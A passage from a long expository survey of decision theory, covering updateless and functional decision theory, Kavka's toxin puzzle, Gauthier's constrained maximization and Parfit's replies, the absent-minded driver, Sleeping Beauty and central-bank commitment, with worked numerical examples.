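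The wiki also quotes Soares on a deeper difference, over what "given" means in "given that my response is a". In FDT, the agent's decision function is a node in a graph. The agent imagines setting that node to a different output and traces what would follow. According to Soares, Dai doesn't endorse this and wants a method in which the agent is unsure what its own program returns, as it might be unsure of a distant digit of pi, and conditions on each possible answer.

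Conditioning on an act fails when the agent is certain it won't take that act, because the act then has probability zero and the conditional expectation is undefined. Adding a little randomness doesn't solve the problem. Soares and Fallenstein show this with an agent that is almost sure to take a poor act and would take the best one only if a cosmic ray struck it. Given that it takes the best act, it has probably been damaged and should give up a lot to be reset. The agent therefore judges the best act to be bad because of what would have caused it. Demski and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent does not yet know the details of its own policy.

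Setting the node by hand avoids misleading evidence of this kind, but the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that to evaluate an act FDT does not recommend, the agent must suppose that FDT recommended it, which is logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, but someone still has to specify how likely each outcome is under an impossible supposition. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, tried to do so with graphical models and a search for proofs. Until some such method works, neither FDT nor UDT can be applied mechanically to a new problem, although in the standard puzzles it is usually clear what the answer should be.

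### Two changes to an ordinary decision rule

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, keep the question of dependence apart from the question of updating. In their graphs, every variable has a second node for the mechanism that sets its value. The mechanism behind a decision D is the decision rule, written D̃, which assigns an act to each observation. A predictor's forecast depends on D̃. The theories then differ in which quantity the agent maximizes:

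- EDT: E[U | D = d, observations]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), observations]
- FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

Here "do" means setting a variable from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. In FDT, the graph's arrows also represent logical dependence, so changing the agent's rule changes the rule of an identical program elsewhere.

The main test is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. A predictor that is right 99% of the time puts $1,000,000 in one box only if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing that money, would leave the $1,000 in the other box. Followers of CDT and EDT take both boxes and can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An agent that had committed in advance to leaving the $1,000 whenever it saw the $1,000,000 could expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

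MacDermott and colleagues find that an agent acts as it would have wished to bind itself only if it both chooses a whole decision rule, rather than a single act, and stops conditioning on what it observes. If it sees the million and chooses a rule but still conditions on what it sees, a rule of taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and a rule of taking one yields $1,000,000, so it takes both. If it ignores what it sees but, like a follower of CDT, intervenes only on its act, taking both boxes is again worth $1,000 more, because the forecast depends on the rule and so does not change with the act. An agent that makes both changes leaves the $1,000. MacDermott and colleagues therefore prefer the word "updatelessness" to Soares and Fallenstein's "policy selection", since selecting a policy with updated probabilities changes almost nothing.

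Combining the two ways of treating observations with three kinds of dependence gives six theories.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
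| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

The transparent boxes case separates updateless theories from updateful ones, whatever view of dependence they use. The twin case instead separates theories by their view of dependence. Neither player observes anything before choosing, so updatelessness makes no difference, and updateless CDT still defects because one player's rule does not physically cause the other's.

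UDT1 makes one of the two changes completely and the other only in part. The agent stops conditioning on its observation, but it chooses only one entry in its decision rule and predicts what the others will be. This works for the transparent boxes, where the agent can decide separately what to do on seeing an empty box, but not for the buttons, where the payoff depends on two entries jointly. MacDermott and colleagues don't face this difficulty because they consider problems with one decision and, for simplicity, treat FDT as choosing the whole rule.

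The graphs also show how to state such puzzles without contradiction. If the predictor forecasts whether the agent will take one box, an agent can make the forecast wrong by taking one box only when the million is missing. The agent can't do this if the predictor instead forecasts what it would do on seeing the million. Counterfactual mugging already avoids the problem, because its predictor forecasts how the agent would respond to tails.

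MacDermott and colleagues are less sure how to classify UDT itself. Dai meant it to be evidential, but it seems to differ from updateless EDT on the smoking lesion, a puzzle in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer but smoking itself is harmless. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to read UDT as relying on logical causes, like FDT. They also think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. Updateless EDT needs only ordinary conditional probabilities, while FDT relies on logical interventions, and nobody can yet explain how an agent would work out their consequences.

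### Dai's later doubts

UDT1.1 left other problems unsolved. In a note from January 2011, published in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, Dai described two agents, both running UDT1 or UDT1.1, who play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, one with vastly more time to compute than the other. While working out the consequences of its own move, the player with more time is likely to simulate the other and so learn what it does. The player has in effect made an observation by thinking. Choosing a policy over its inputs doesn't protect it, because its inputs have not changed.

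By September 2023 Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. His post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists seven problems for which he knew of no definitive solution. We have already seen two of them: how to define logical dependence, and how humans could reason about it at all when, unlike S, they cannot read their own source code.

Another concerns values that refer to oneself. Before the predictor copies her, a selfish person may want both copies to do well. Afterwards, copy 1 may prefer $10 for herself to $20 for copy 2. UDT avoids the conflict because its utility function ranks ways the whole world might go, without reference to "me". But people do seem to have such values. Dai was also uneasy about how UDT handles anthropic reasoning, which deals with what to infer from one's own existence. This was the topic that had first led him towards updatelessness.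 UDT treats rival views about anthropic reasoning as different preferences, and he asked whether that is right and where the preferences would come from.

Dai found game theory more confusing under UDT than under CDT. He also saw no clear way to extend updatelessness to logical facts or to deal with commitment races, in which each party gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has done. He gave a case in which followers of CDT do better than followers of UDT. Suppose 90% of a population follow UDT and 10% follow CDT, nobody can tell which is which, and random pairs play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. If the followers of UDT cooperate, they average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while the followers of CDT average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The cooperators have no reason to regret their policy, since they would get only 1 each if they all defected. But the followers of CDT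 have no reason to switch either, which makes it harder to present UDT as a plain improvement. One commenter replied that it is always an advantage if others believe their choices are correlated with yours and you know they are not.

Another commenter, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, thought the list was too pessimistic and said that progress in that field had tended to support UDT's recommendations, though not its early formal versions. Dai stood by his description of most of the seven as "wide open", because in his experience approaches to philosophical questions that seem close to a solution tend to run into new problems.

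## The toxin puzzle and constrained maximization: rational dispositions to costly acts

A follower of UDT pays Omega after tails because paying is part of the policy that looked best beforehand. Philosophers had been debating a closely related idea since the 1970s. They asked whether a costly act can be rational because it comes from a disposition, a settled tendency to act in a certain way, that was rational to have.

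### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks your intention. If you pass, the money is in your account by ten in the morning, and you are then free not to drink.

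Most people would accept a day of illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you have either received the money or not, and drinking cannot change that. If you foresee this at midnight, you expect not to drink, so you do not intend to. Planning to form the intention and drop it later fails for the same reason. The contract also forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

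Kavka argues that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act, rather than an order one gives oneself. The million dollars is an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, and people cannot intend things at will any more than they can believe things at will.

A follower of UDT has an easier time. Let a be the probability that the scanner finds the intention in an agent whose policy is to drink, and b the probability that it finds the intention in an agent whose policy is not to. If the illness is as bad as losing $10,000, drinking is the better policy when

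(a − b) × $1,000,000 > $10,000,

so a has to exceed b by more than one percentage point. An agent who knows that she will still act on this calculation tomorrow afternoon expects to drink, and can sincerely intend to. Kavka adds that you may be the first person to receive the offer, or that past winners may have drunk less often than past losers. If the record of past winners and losers were a good guide to the agent's own case, a would be lower than b, and UDT too would favour leaving the toxin alone.

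Kavka had made similar points in 1978 about deterrence, where the intention to retaliate is conditional on being attacked. Suppose an attack would do a country 100 units of harm, and retaliating would do it another 50 without repairing anything. The enemy attacks with a probability of 20% if it expects no retaliation and 2% if it expects some. A policy of retaliating then has an expected loss of 0.02 × 150 = 3, compared with 0.2 × 100 = 20 for a policy of never retaliating. But once an attack has happened, retaliating raises the country's loss from 100 to 150. A country whose threat succeeds never has to carry it out, whereas someone who wins the million by sincerely intending to drink the toxin must expect to be ill.

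### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

David Gauthier thought that acts of this kind could be rational, and he wanted to show that morality could rest on them. *The Incompleat Egoist* (Gauthier, 1983) starts with egoists, people who maximize whatever they themselves value. Ten of them can each pay $5 for a unit of a public good that gives each of them a $1 benefit. If everyone pays, each ends up $5 ahead. But if n others pay, an egoist gets n − 4 dollars by paying and n dollars by not paying, so nobody pays and nobody gains.

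Each egoist can say that he did the best he could, given what the others did. Gauthier replies that an egoist's way of choosing also affects the opportunities he gets. A conditional cooperator cooperates with those she expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. If people can read one another's dispositions, other conditional cooperators will cooperate with her but not with an egoist. Gauthier does not rely on reputation, and he applies the argument even to someone who will face such a choice only once in her life. In 1967 he had thought it paradoxical that advantage could justify accepting a real disadvantage, but by 1983 he believed he had been wrong.

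His book *Morals by Agreement* (1986) calls the conditional cooperator a constrained maximizer and the egoist a straightforward maximizer. It also states how well people must be able to read one another. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, let a lone defector get 1, each of two cooperators u″, each of two defectors u′, and a lone cooperator 0. Three probabilities then matter:

- r is the probability that a randomly chosen partner is a constrained maximizer.
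- p is the probability that two constrained maximizers who meet recognize each other and cooperate.
- q is the probability that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one fails to recognize him although he recognizes her, so that she cooperates and he defects.

Anyone can expect at least u′ from mutual defection, apart from successful cooperation and mistakes. The two dispositions therefore have these expected values:

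constrained: u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

straightforward: u′ + rq(1 − u′)

Constrained maximization is the better disposition if

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/(r(u″ − u′)).

With u″ = 2/3, u′ = 1/3 and half the population constrained, the right-hand side is 2 + 1 = 3. Constrained maximizers must be more than three times as likely to cooperate with each other as to fall victim to an egoist. If q is 0.2, for example, p must be above 0.6. If only a tenth of the population is constrained, p/q must exceed 11, which is impossible with q at 0.2 because p cannot exceed 1.

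The formula treats r as given. Franssen, in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument arguably fits only a single actor entering a population of people who simply follow rules. When two rational actors meet, each also has to consider which disposition the other will choose. With the same payoffs, p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, a constrained maximizer expects 0.60 against another constrained maximizer, while a straightforward maximizer expects only 0.47. Against a straightforward maximizer, a constrained maximizer expects 0.27 and a straightforward one 0.33. Each actor does best to match the other's disposition, so the case for becoming a constrained maximizer depends on already expecting the other actor to be one.

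Even when the disposition benefits an agent, the cooperative act it leads to has a lower payoff than defecting. A constrained maximizer who has correctly recognized another would get 1 by defecting but gets only 2/3 by cooperating. Gauthier therefore needs a further premise, that an act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition.

### Parfit's rational irrationality

Derek Parfit rejected that premise. He argued that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, and that the resulting acts are still irrational. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) gives an example called Schelling's Case, in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees that threats are now useless and prepares to leave. While insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to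 preserve them.

Gauthier answers that the crazy acts convince the robber, so they benefit the man and are rational on any view. Parfit changes the example so that the robber watches the man take the drug and knows what it does. In this version, burning the manuscripts achieves nothing, but it comes from an advantageous disposition, so it is still rational on Gauthier's view. Parfit finds this very hard to believe.

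Philosophers had a similar dispute about deterrence. David Lewis held that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do it. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. According to Parfit, the policy requires only the intention, and the acts are its unwelcome side effects. A person can want a situation that has a side effect without approving of the side effect.

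Parfit also asked when a disposition has to be beneficial. Gauthier first held that an act is rational if the agent acquired the disposition behind it because she reasonably believed that having it would make her life go better. Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to explode a bomb, and she protects her freedom by becoming disposed to ignore threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational for her to refuse and die.

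Gauthier later added that the agent must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made her life go better. Someone about to die because she ignores threats no longer has such a reason. But suppose the disposition had already saved her life once, and rescuers have just landed, so she would soon be free if she handed over the coconut. Acquiring the disposition was good for her life as a whole, so even on the revised view it is rational to refuse and die. Gauthier could avoid this by requiring that the disposition be beneficial at the time of acting. But then, Parfit argues, he could no longer show that it is rational to keep a promise one could break secretly and quickly, because one would benefit from ceasing to be trustworthy for just that long.

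The choice among these versions also matters for the puzzles about predictors. Suppose the agent in each case below deliberately acquired the relevant disposition in advance.

| Costly act | Disposition looked good when acquired | Acquiring it still looks good for life as a whole | Disposition is good to have now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the fatal threat | rational | no support | no support |
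| Ignoring it after the disposition once saved her life | rational | rational | no support |
| Drinking the toxin with the million in the bank | rational | rational | no support |
| Paying Omega after tails | rational | no support | no support |

After tails, the agent knows that her disposition to pay has cost her $100 and earned her nothing. Gauthier's revision in response to the coconut example therefore also removes his grounds for paying in counterfactual mugging. UDT can support paying only because it keeps the ex ante standard he gave up.

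Parfit also reports Shelly Kagan's objection to Gauthier's original argument. That argument used the standard self-interest theory to show that we should stop believing it and adopt Gauthier's theory instead. The two theories are incompatible, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the standard theory is false, its advice about what to believe is irrelevant. The same objection applies to anyone who defends UDT only by saying that a follower of CDT would want to become updateless. That would show that CDT favours the change, not that the resulting acts are rational. Defenders of UDT can avoid the objection by starting from the ex ante standard, but then they have to defend that standard directly.

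### Judging a rule nobody adopted

UDT and Gauthier's theory both judge an act by the general rule it belongs to. But Gauthier's agent must have a disposition, usually one she chose, and it benefits her because other people can detect it. A follower of UDT who had never heard of such games before the coin landed has adopted no relevant disposition. She still pays, because she works out at that moment which policy is best by her prior and follows it.

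A policy can also be more specific than a character trait, since it assigns a separate act to each observation. On the island, a follower of UDT would ask whether an exception for this particular threat would have encouraged others. If she can tell that the threat is a lapse, which her companion would have made whatever her policy was, the exception would not have encouraged other threats, so she hands over the coconut. If she cannot distinguish a lapse from a calculated threat, a policy of giving in to one is also a policy of giving in to the other. She may then have to refuse and die, if she thought the risk worth taking to avoid slavery.

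Parfit's point about side effects also has less force when the benefit depends on the act itself. In Schelling's Case, the robber responds to the man's insanity, and burning the manuscripts is a side effect. A perfect Omega responds to whether the agent would pay, so she can't win the prize on heads unless she would pay on tails. But Parfit could still say that being an agent who would pay is useful while paying is irrational, since after tails the payment brings the actual agent nothing.

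### Schwarz's critique

Schwarz takes much the same position against functional decision theory (FDT), which he says closely resembles Gauthier's proposal. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines a man who can avoid ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the man is certain that nothing like this will happen to him again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since the man is already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

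The example works only if the blackmailer is extraordinarily reliable. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, and the blackmailer misjudges both payers and refusers with probability e. A policy of refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average, and a policy of paying costs (1 − e) × $1. Refusing is better only if e is below about one in a million. If the blackmailer were wrong once in a thousand times, followers of FDT and UDT would also pay.

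Defenders of FDT say that its followers do better, but Schwarz answers that this depends on the comparison. Among people who are already being blackmailed, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. If an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime counts the blackmail it avoids, FDT may do better. But it would do badly in a world where someone punished agents for following it. A commenter replied that this can happen to any theory, so it can hardly count against FDT in particular. Schwarz thinks a better test is to compare the theories' results across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them. But choosing that test assumes that the agent should ignore how its policy affected which problem it faces, which is what the two sides disagree about.

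Schwarz would rather change what agents want. A follower of CDT who is too proud to submit will refuse the blackmailer. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, someone who cares as much about her twin's prison sentence as about her own will stay silent. If the twin stays silent, her silence cuts their combined sentence from ten years to two, and if the twin confesses, the total is ten years either way. Changing what agents want does not help with Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks predictors like the one in that problem practically never arise in worlds like ours.

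He also gives an example in which followers of FDT lead worse lives. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a childless life is worth 10 to him, a miserable life 3 and never having existed 0. Let s be the probability that his father would have had no children if FDT recommended against it. Under FDT, staying childless is then worth 10(1 − s), so a follower of FDT has children whenever s is above 0.7. A follower of CDT stays childless because he knows that he already exists.

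A defender can reply that the comparison leaves out the people who would never have been born, much as a comparison of payers and refusers after tails leaves out the winners. It is still an odd reason to have a child. The example also goes well beyond Gauthier's theory, because the man counts the effects of his father's decision.

### Keeping faith with an earlier self

Some people sympathetic to updatelessness think that both sides could agree if they stopped arguing about the word "rational". They would let CDT or EDT determine which act is rational, and add a separate principle of loyalty to one's past self. The agent commits now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. She then refuses predictable blackmailers and pays Omega, without claiming that either act is rational when she performs it. This is close to Parfit's view that it may be rational to acquire a disposition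 to act irrationally.

The principle makes even extreme cases easier to understand. William MacAskill imagined an agent who must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but the agent can see a bomb in it that will kill her if she takes it. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because it predicted she would take the right-hand box, and its predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. Even if she values her life at $1 billion, a policy of taking the left-hand box has an expected cost of a tiny fraction of a cent, so an updateless agent takes it and dies. This sounds absurd when described as the best choice available to her. It is easier to imagine someone doing it out of loyalty to a commitment, although one can still ask why she should be loyal when it will kill her.

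The toxin puzzle suggests that the commitment may be hard to make. If Kavka is right about intentions, a person who sees no reason to drink tomorrow cannot simply resolve to do it. She would have to treat loyalty to her past self as a reason in its own right. Kavka allows for this when he mentions "strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. Such a person could promise herself to drink, and win the million. Under the proposal, everyone would in effect have to become like that, and how far people can is a question for psychology.

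The proposal also requires less than UDT does of someone who first considers it after the coin has landed tails, because she has no earlier promise to keep.

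## The absent-minded driver and the central bank: optimal plans in game theory and economics

An agent who refuses to pay Omega after tails, or who doesn't drink the toxin, knows something it did not know when it would have made the plan. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) found a case where the plan and the act seem to conflict even though the agent has learned nothing new and its preferences haven't changed.

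A man in a bar is planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other, so his plan has to be the same for both.

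If he can't randomize, the best he can do is to drive on every time and collect 1, because a plan to exit takes him off at the first exit. Randomizing helps. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, he takes the second exit with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. The case needs no predictor because, as Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* notes, the correlation between the two decisions comes only from the driver's imperfect memory.

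### Second thoughts at the intersection

Now he reaches an intersection and wonders which one it is. If he made this trip many times, he would reach the first intersection every time and the second on two trips out of three, so 60% of his arrivals would be at the first. With these beliefs he reconsiders p. A value of p is worth 4p − 3p² if he is at the first intersection and 4 − 3p if he is at the second, so overall it is worth

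0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p).

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan, so he seems to have good reason to exit more often than he intended. But a driver who continued with probability 1/3 on every trip would average only 1. He would also reach the second intersection less often, so his beliefs would change and he would want to revise the plan again. The only plan he would not want to revise is to exit with probability 5/9, which averages about 1.19.

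Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that there is no inconsistency. A driver at one intersection decides only what to do there. He knows that the same reasoning will occur to him at the other intersection, but he can't control from here what he does there. He should therefore hold the other choice fixed at 2/3 and compare two acts:

- Continuing is worth 2 at the first intersection, since he then has a 2/3 chance of getting 1 and a 1/3 chance of getting 4. It is worth 1 at the second. The average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.
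- Exiting is worth 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second. The average is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.

Exiting and continuing have the same expected payoff, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. Itzhak Gilboa reached the same plan by treating the driver as two people, each of whom takes the other's behaviour as given. Gilboa's version also has a solution in which one person always exits and the other always continues. That solution has an expected payoff of 2, but a single driver with such limited memory could not carry it out.

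Piccione and Rubinstein were not persuaded. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they asked why a driver should regard a change of mind as a one-off when he will face identical circumstances later. In their variant, a computer program produces the driver's choice at each intersection. He can type Y to carry it out, or N to replace the program permanently with one that continues with some other probability. They say that, intuitively, a rational driver whose program computes the rational strategy would always type Y.

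That intuition looks wrong, even by the ex ante standard. Suppose N installs a program that continues with probability 1/3. A driver who always types Y averages 4/3. Now consider a driver who types N a quarter of the time at each intersection. If he types N at the first, he averages 1. If he types Y there, he has a 2/3 chance of reaching the second intersection, where he can expect 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.25. His overall average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3 × 2.25 = 1.375, which is better than 4/3. The new program acts as a crude memory because it can carry information from the first intersection to the second. The driver's second thoughts were right for a problem in which changes persist, but he made his plan in the bar for a problem in which they don't.

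### Why CDT endorses the best plan

The tie between continuing and exiting is no accident. Suppose the driver's plan is to continue with any probability p. He visits the first intersection once per trip, where continuing instead of exiting gains him 4 − 3p. He visits the second p times per trip on average, where continuing loses him 3. Weighted by visits, the gain is

(4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p,

which is exactly the slope of the plan's ex ante value. Continuing therefore looks better at an intersection whenever a slightly higher p would have made a better plan. At the best plan the slope is zero and neither act looks better.

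The same connection underlies Piccione and Rubinstein's general theorem that CDT endorses every ex ante optimal policy in such problems. The theorem requires the agent's probability of being at each point to be proportional to how often it expects to be there. Later writers call this rule generalized thirding. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) use it in a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*, in which someone passes one point on every trip and another on half of them. At either point, he should assign a probability of two-thirds to being at the first.

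The result fails if the driver instead gives each complete trip its ex ante probability and divides this equally between the intersections on it. Under the best plan, he then assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first intersection. Continuing has an expected payoff of 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he would rather continue for certain.

This second rule has the attraction of keeping the trip's value at 4/3, but it recommends the wrong act. With generalized thirding, the driver values the trip at 4/3 in the bar and at 1.6 as soon as he reaches an intersection, even though he knew he would reach one. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out that he would then refuse 4/3 to call off the trip, although he thought it a fair price in the bar. The value rises because trips that pass two intersections tend to have higher payoffs and also count twice.

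The converse of the theorem fails, since a policy can pass CDT's test without being optimal. In a version of the two-button problem where the agent isn't told which try it is on, pressing green with probability g each time is worth 10g² + 5(1 − g)² dollars. Always pressing green passes the test. Always pressing red also passes, because changing one press to green would earn nothing. Pressing green with probability 1/3 passes too, because each button is then worth $3.33, with green having a 1/3 chance of earning $10 and red a 2/3 chance of earning $5. This is the lowest value for any g. UDT1.1 would reject both this policy and always pressing red.

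### Predictors and imperfect copies

The driver's two decisions come from the same mind in the same state, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem may not run a copy of the agent. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* extends the theorem to many such cases.

Its simplest example is a predictor who is right 75% of the time. We can imagine that this predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the box at random or to simulate the agent and act on the simulated choice. By generalized thirding, the agent has a 1/3 probability of being the simulation. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation and loses $1,000 otherwise, so a follower of CDT takes one box, for an expected advantage of about $332,667.

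A harder example pairs Dorothea with her twin Theodora in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories, decides twice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would cooperate at this rate if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time and followed the majority five times out of six. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea assigns probability 1/7 to being the real one.

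| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Her ex ante expected utility | Endorsed by CDT with these beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | yes |
| about 0.36 | 1.68, the minimum | yes |
| about 0.88 | 2.19, the maximum | yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | no |

The paper handles more general cases without explicit simulations. The agent weights each predictor or twin by how strongly its behaviour would respond to a small change in the agent's own policy. If the functions describing these responses have derivatives, CDT endorses every ex ante optimal policy. If the functions are merely continuous, simulations can approximate the problem ever more closely, and some of the policies CDT endorses in these approximations converge on the optimal ones.

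The construction fails when responses jump. Suppose a predictor fills the box only if the agent's chance of taking one box is at least 50%. At exactly 50%, any shift towards taking both boxes loses the million, so there is no finite rate of response to use as a weight. The paper proves that for some problems with jumps, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief works. "Reasonable" here means that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, believes its act makes that copy more likely to act the same way, and gives no credence to situations that never arise. The results also require the agent and its dependants to randomize independently each time they act.

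Even where the construction works, it requires strange beliefs. If Dorothea wears red shoes and her twin wears blue ones, Dorothea can see which twin she is. Yet to cooperate on causal grounds, she must still give some credence to being the other twin. The paper openly looks for beliefs that would justify good policies. It shows that CDT can be reconciled with ex ante optimality in smooth problems, but someone who doubts the ex ante standard has little independent reason to adopt those beliefs.

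### Anthropic decision theory

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) prefers to do without self-locating probabilities. His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking. "Halfers" think that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2, and "thirders" think it should be 1/3.

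Armstrong offers her a coupon at each waking that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and asks what price x she should pay. If she cares about the total gain over all her wakings, a policy of buying is worth

0.5 × 2(1 − x) − 0.5 × x = 1 − 1.5x,

so she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she cares about the average gain per waking, it is worth 0.5(1 − x) − 0.5x, and she should buy below £1/2. Even a selfish Beauty can end up with either price, depending on whether she identifies with one particular body or with anybody who shares her psychology.

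These prices use only the coin's ordinary probability of one-half. They match the bets one would expect from thirders and halfers, but a person's bets don't reveal which she is. A thirder who follows CDT and a halfer who follows EDT both pay up to £2/3. The thirder does so because she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads, and the halfer because she also counts the purchase at the other waking.

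Armstrong's anthropic decision theory extends this approach to agents who are not identical. They look for a "self-confirming linking", a restriction on their joint decisions that holds if they all believe it. Two identical agents can use the linking "we will decide alike" but not "we will decide differently", because they would reach the same decision even if they believed they wouldn't. Each agent then maximizes expected utility given the linking, using the ordinary probabilities. Armstrong describes the theory as the anthropic version of UDT and functional decision theory, and he claims only that following it brings certain gains. Agents with different aims also need to agree on how to divide those gains.

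This makes Dai's unease explicit, since the disagreement between halfers and thirders becomes one about whose gains count. Someone who wants to know how likely it is that the coin landed heads gets no answer, and Armstrong thinks probability is the wrong tool for that question. The absent-minded driver is an easier case. He receives a single payoff at the end of the trip, so he doesn't have to decide how much to care about his other self.

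### Inflation and surprise

A central bank knows what day it is, but it may still be unable to keep to its best plan. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made this problem famous among economists in 1977. In a simple version of it, the public forms an expectation of inflation, πᵉ, and sets wages accordingly. The bank then chooses actual inflation, π, and its loss is

L = ½π² − b(π − πᵉ).

The first term is the harm from inflation. The second is the temporary boost to employment from unexpected inflation, and b measures how much the bank values that boost.

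Suppose the bank acts with discretion, meaning that it chooses π after the public has formed its expectation. Raising inflation slightly adds to the loss at rate π and subtracts from it at rate b, so the bank inflates until π = b. The public can work this out and expects b, so the bank gains nothing from surprise inflation and has a loss of b²/2. If it could commit in advance, πᵉ would equal π whatever it chose, and its loss would be π²/2. It would then choose zero inflation and have a loss of zero.

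With b = 4, for example, discretion leads to inflation of 4 and a loss of 8. A mere promise of zero inflation doesn't help, because if the public believed it, the bank could gain 8 by setting inflation at 4 anyway. The public therefore has no reason to believe the promise.

The public acts as the predictor here. An updateless bank would take into account that πᵉ depends on its policy, and would keep inflation at zero even after the public had set its wages. As in counterfactual mugging, the best policy depends on how accurate the forecast is. If expectations only partly follow the bank's policy, so that πᵉ = kπ, even an updateless bank sets inflation at b(1 − k), which is b/2 when k = ½.

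Economists usually draw a different lesson. They accept that a bank with discretion will choose b, and look for ways to bind it, such as a law, an inflation target or an independent board. On this view, a bank may or may not be able to commit. UDT treats the advance plan as the standard for a rational choice, so the bank should stick to zero even though nothing compels it. The economists' approach is more useful to a government, which can change a bank's rules more easily than the bank's theory of rationality. The public can also check whether the bank is following those rules.

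Recent work still treats commitment as a matter of which actions are open to the bank. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, compare a bank that surprises the public every period with one that credibly announces a path for interest rates in advance. When they apply the method to US interest rates from the start of 2006, the first approach requires large surprises in consecutive periods, and they doubt that the public would keep being surprised.

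They also consider a bank that is still learning how the economy responds. The path it would choose at the outset then generally differs from the path it could expect to follow if it chose again each period. This difference need not involve any inconsistency, because a fixed path, unlike a policy in UDT's sense, leaves out responses to new data.

### Bargaining without knowing the deadline

Forgetfulness can partly substitute for a commitment device. Wittbrodt (2026), in *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, studies a proposer who repeatedly offers one of two deals to a respondent, with a deadline after which both get nothing. The respondent can't tell which round it is. The respondent might be a committee whose mandate specifies which deals to accept regardless of how many rounds remain, as Wittbrodt doesn't mean the memory loss literally.

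Suppose there are two rounds and delay doesn't reduce the value of either deal. The proposer's favourite deal is worth 4 to her and 2 to the respondent, and the other deal is worth 2 to her and 4 to him. A respondent who knew it was the last round would accept 2 rather than get nothing, so the proposer would insist on her favourite and the two would agree on it at once.

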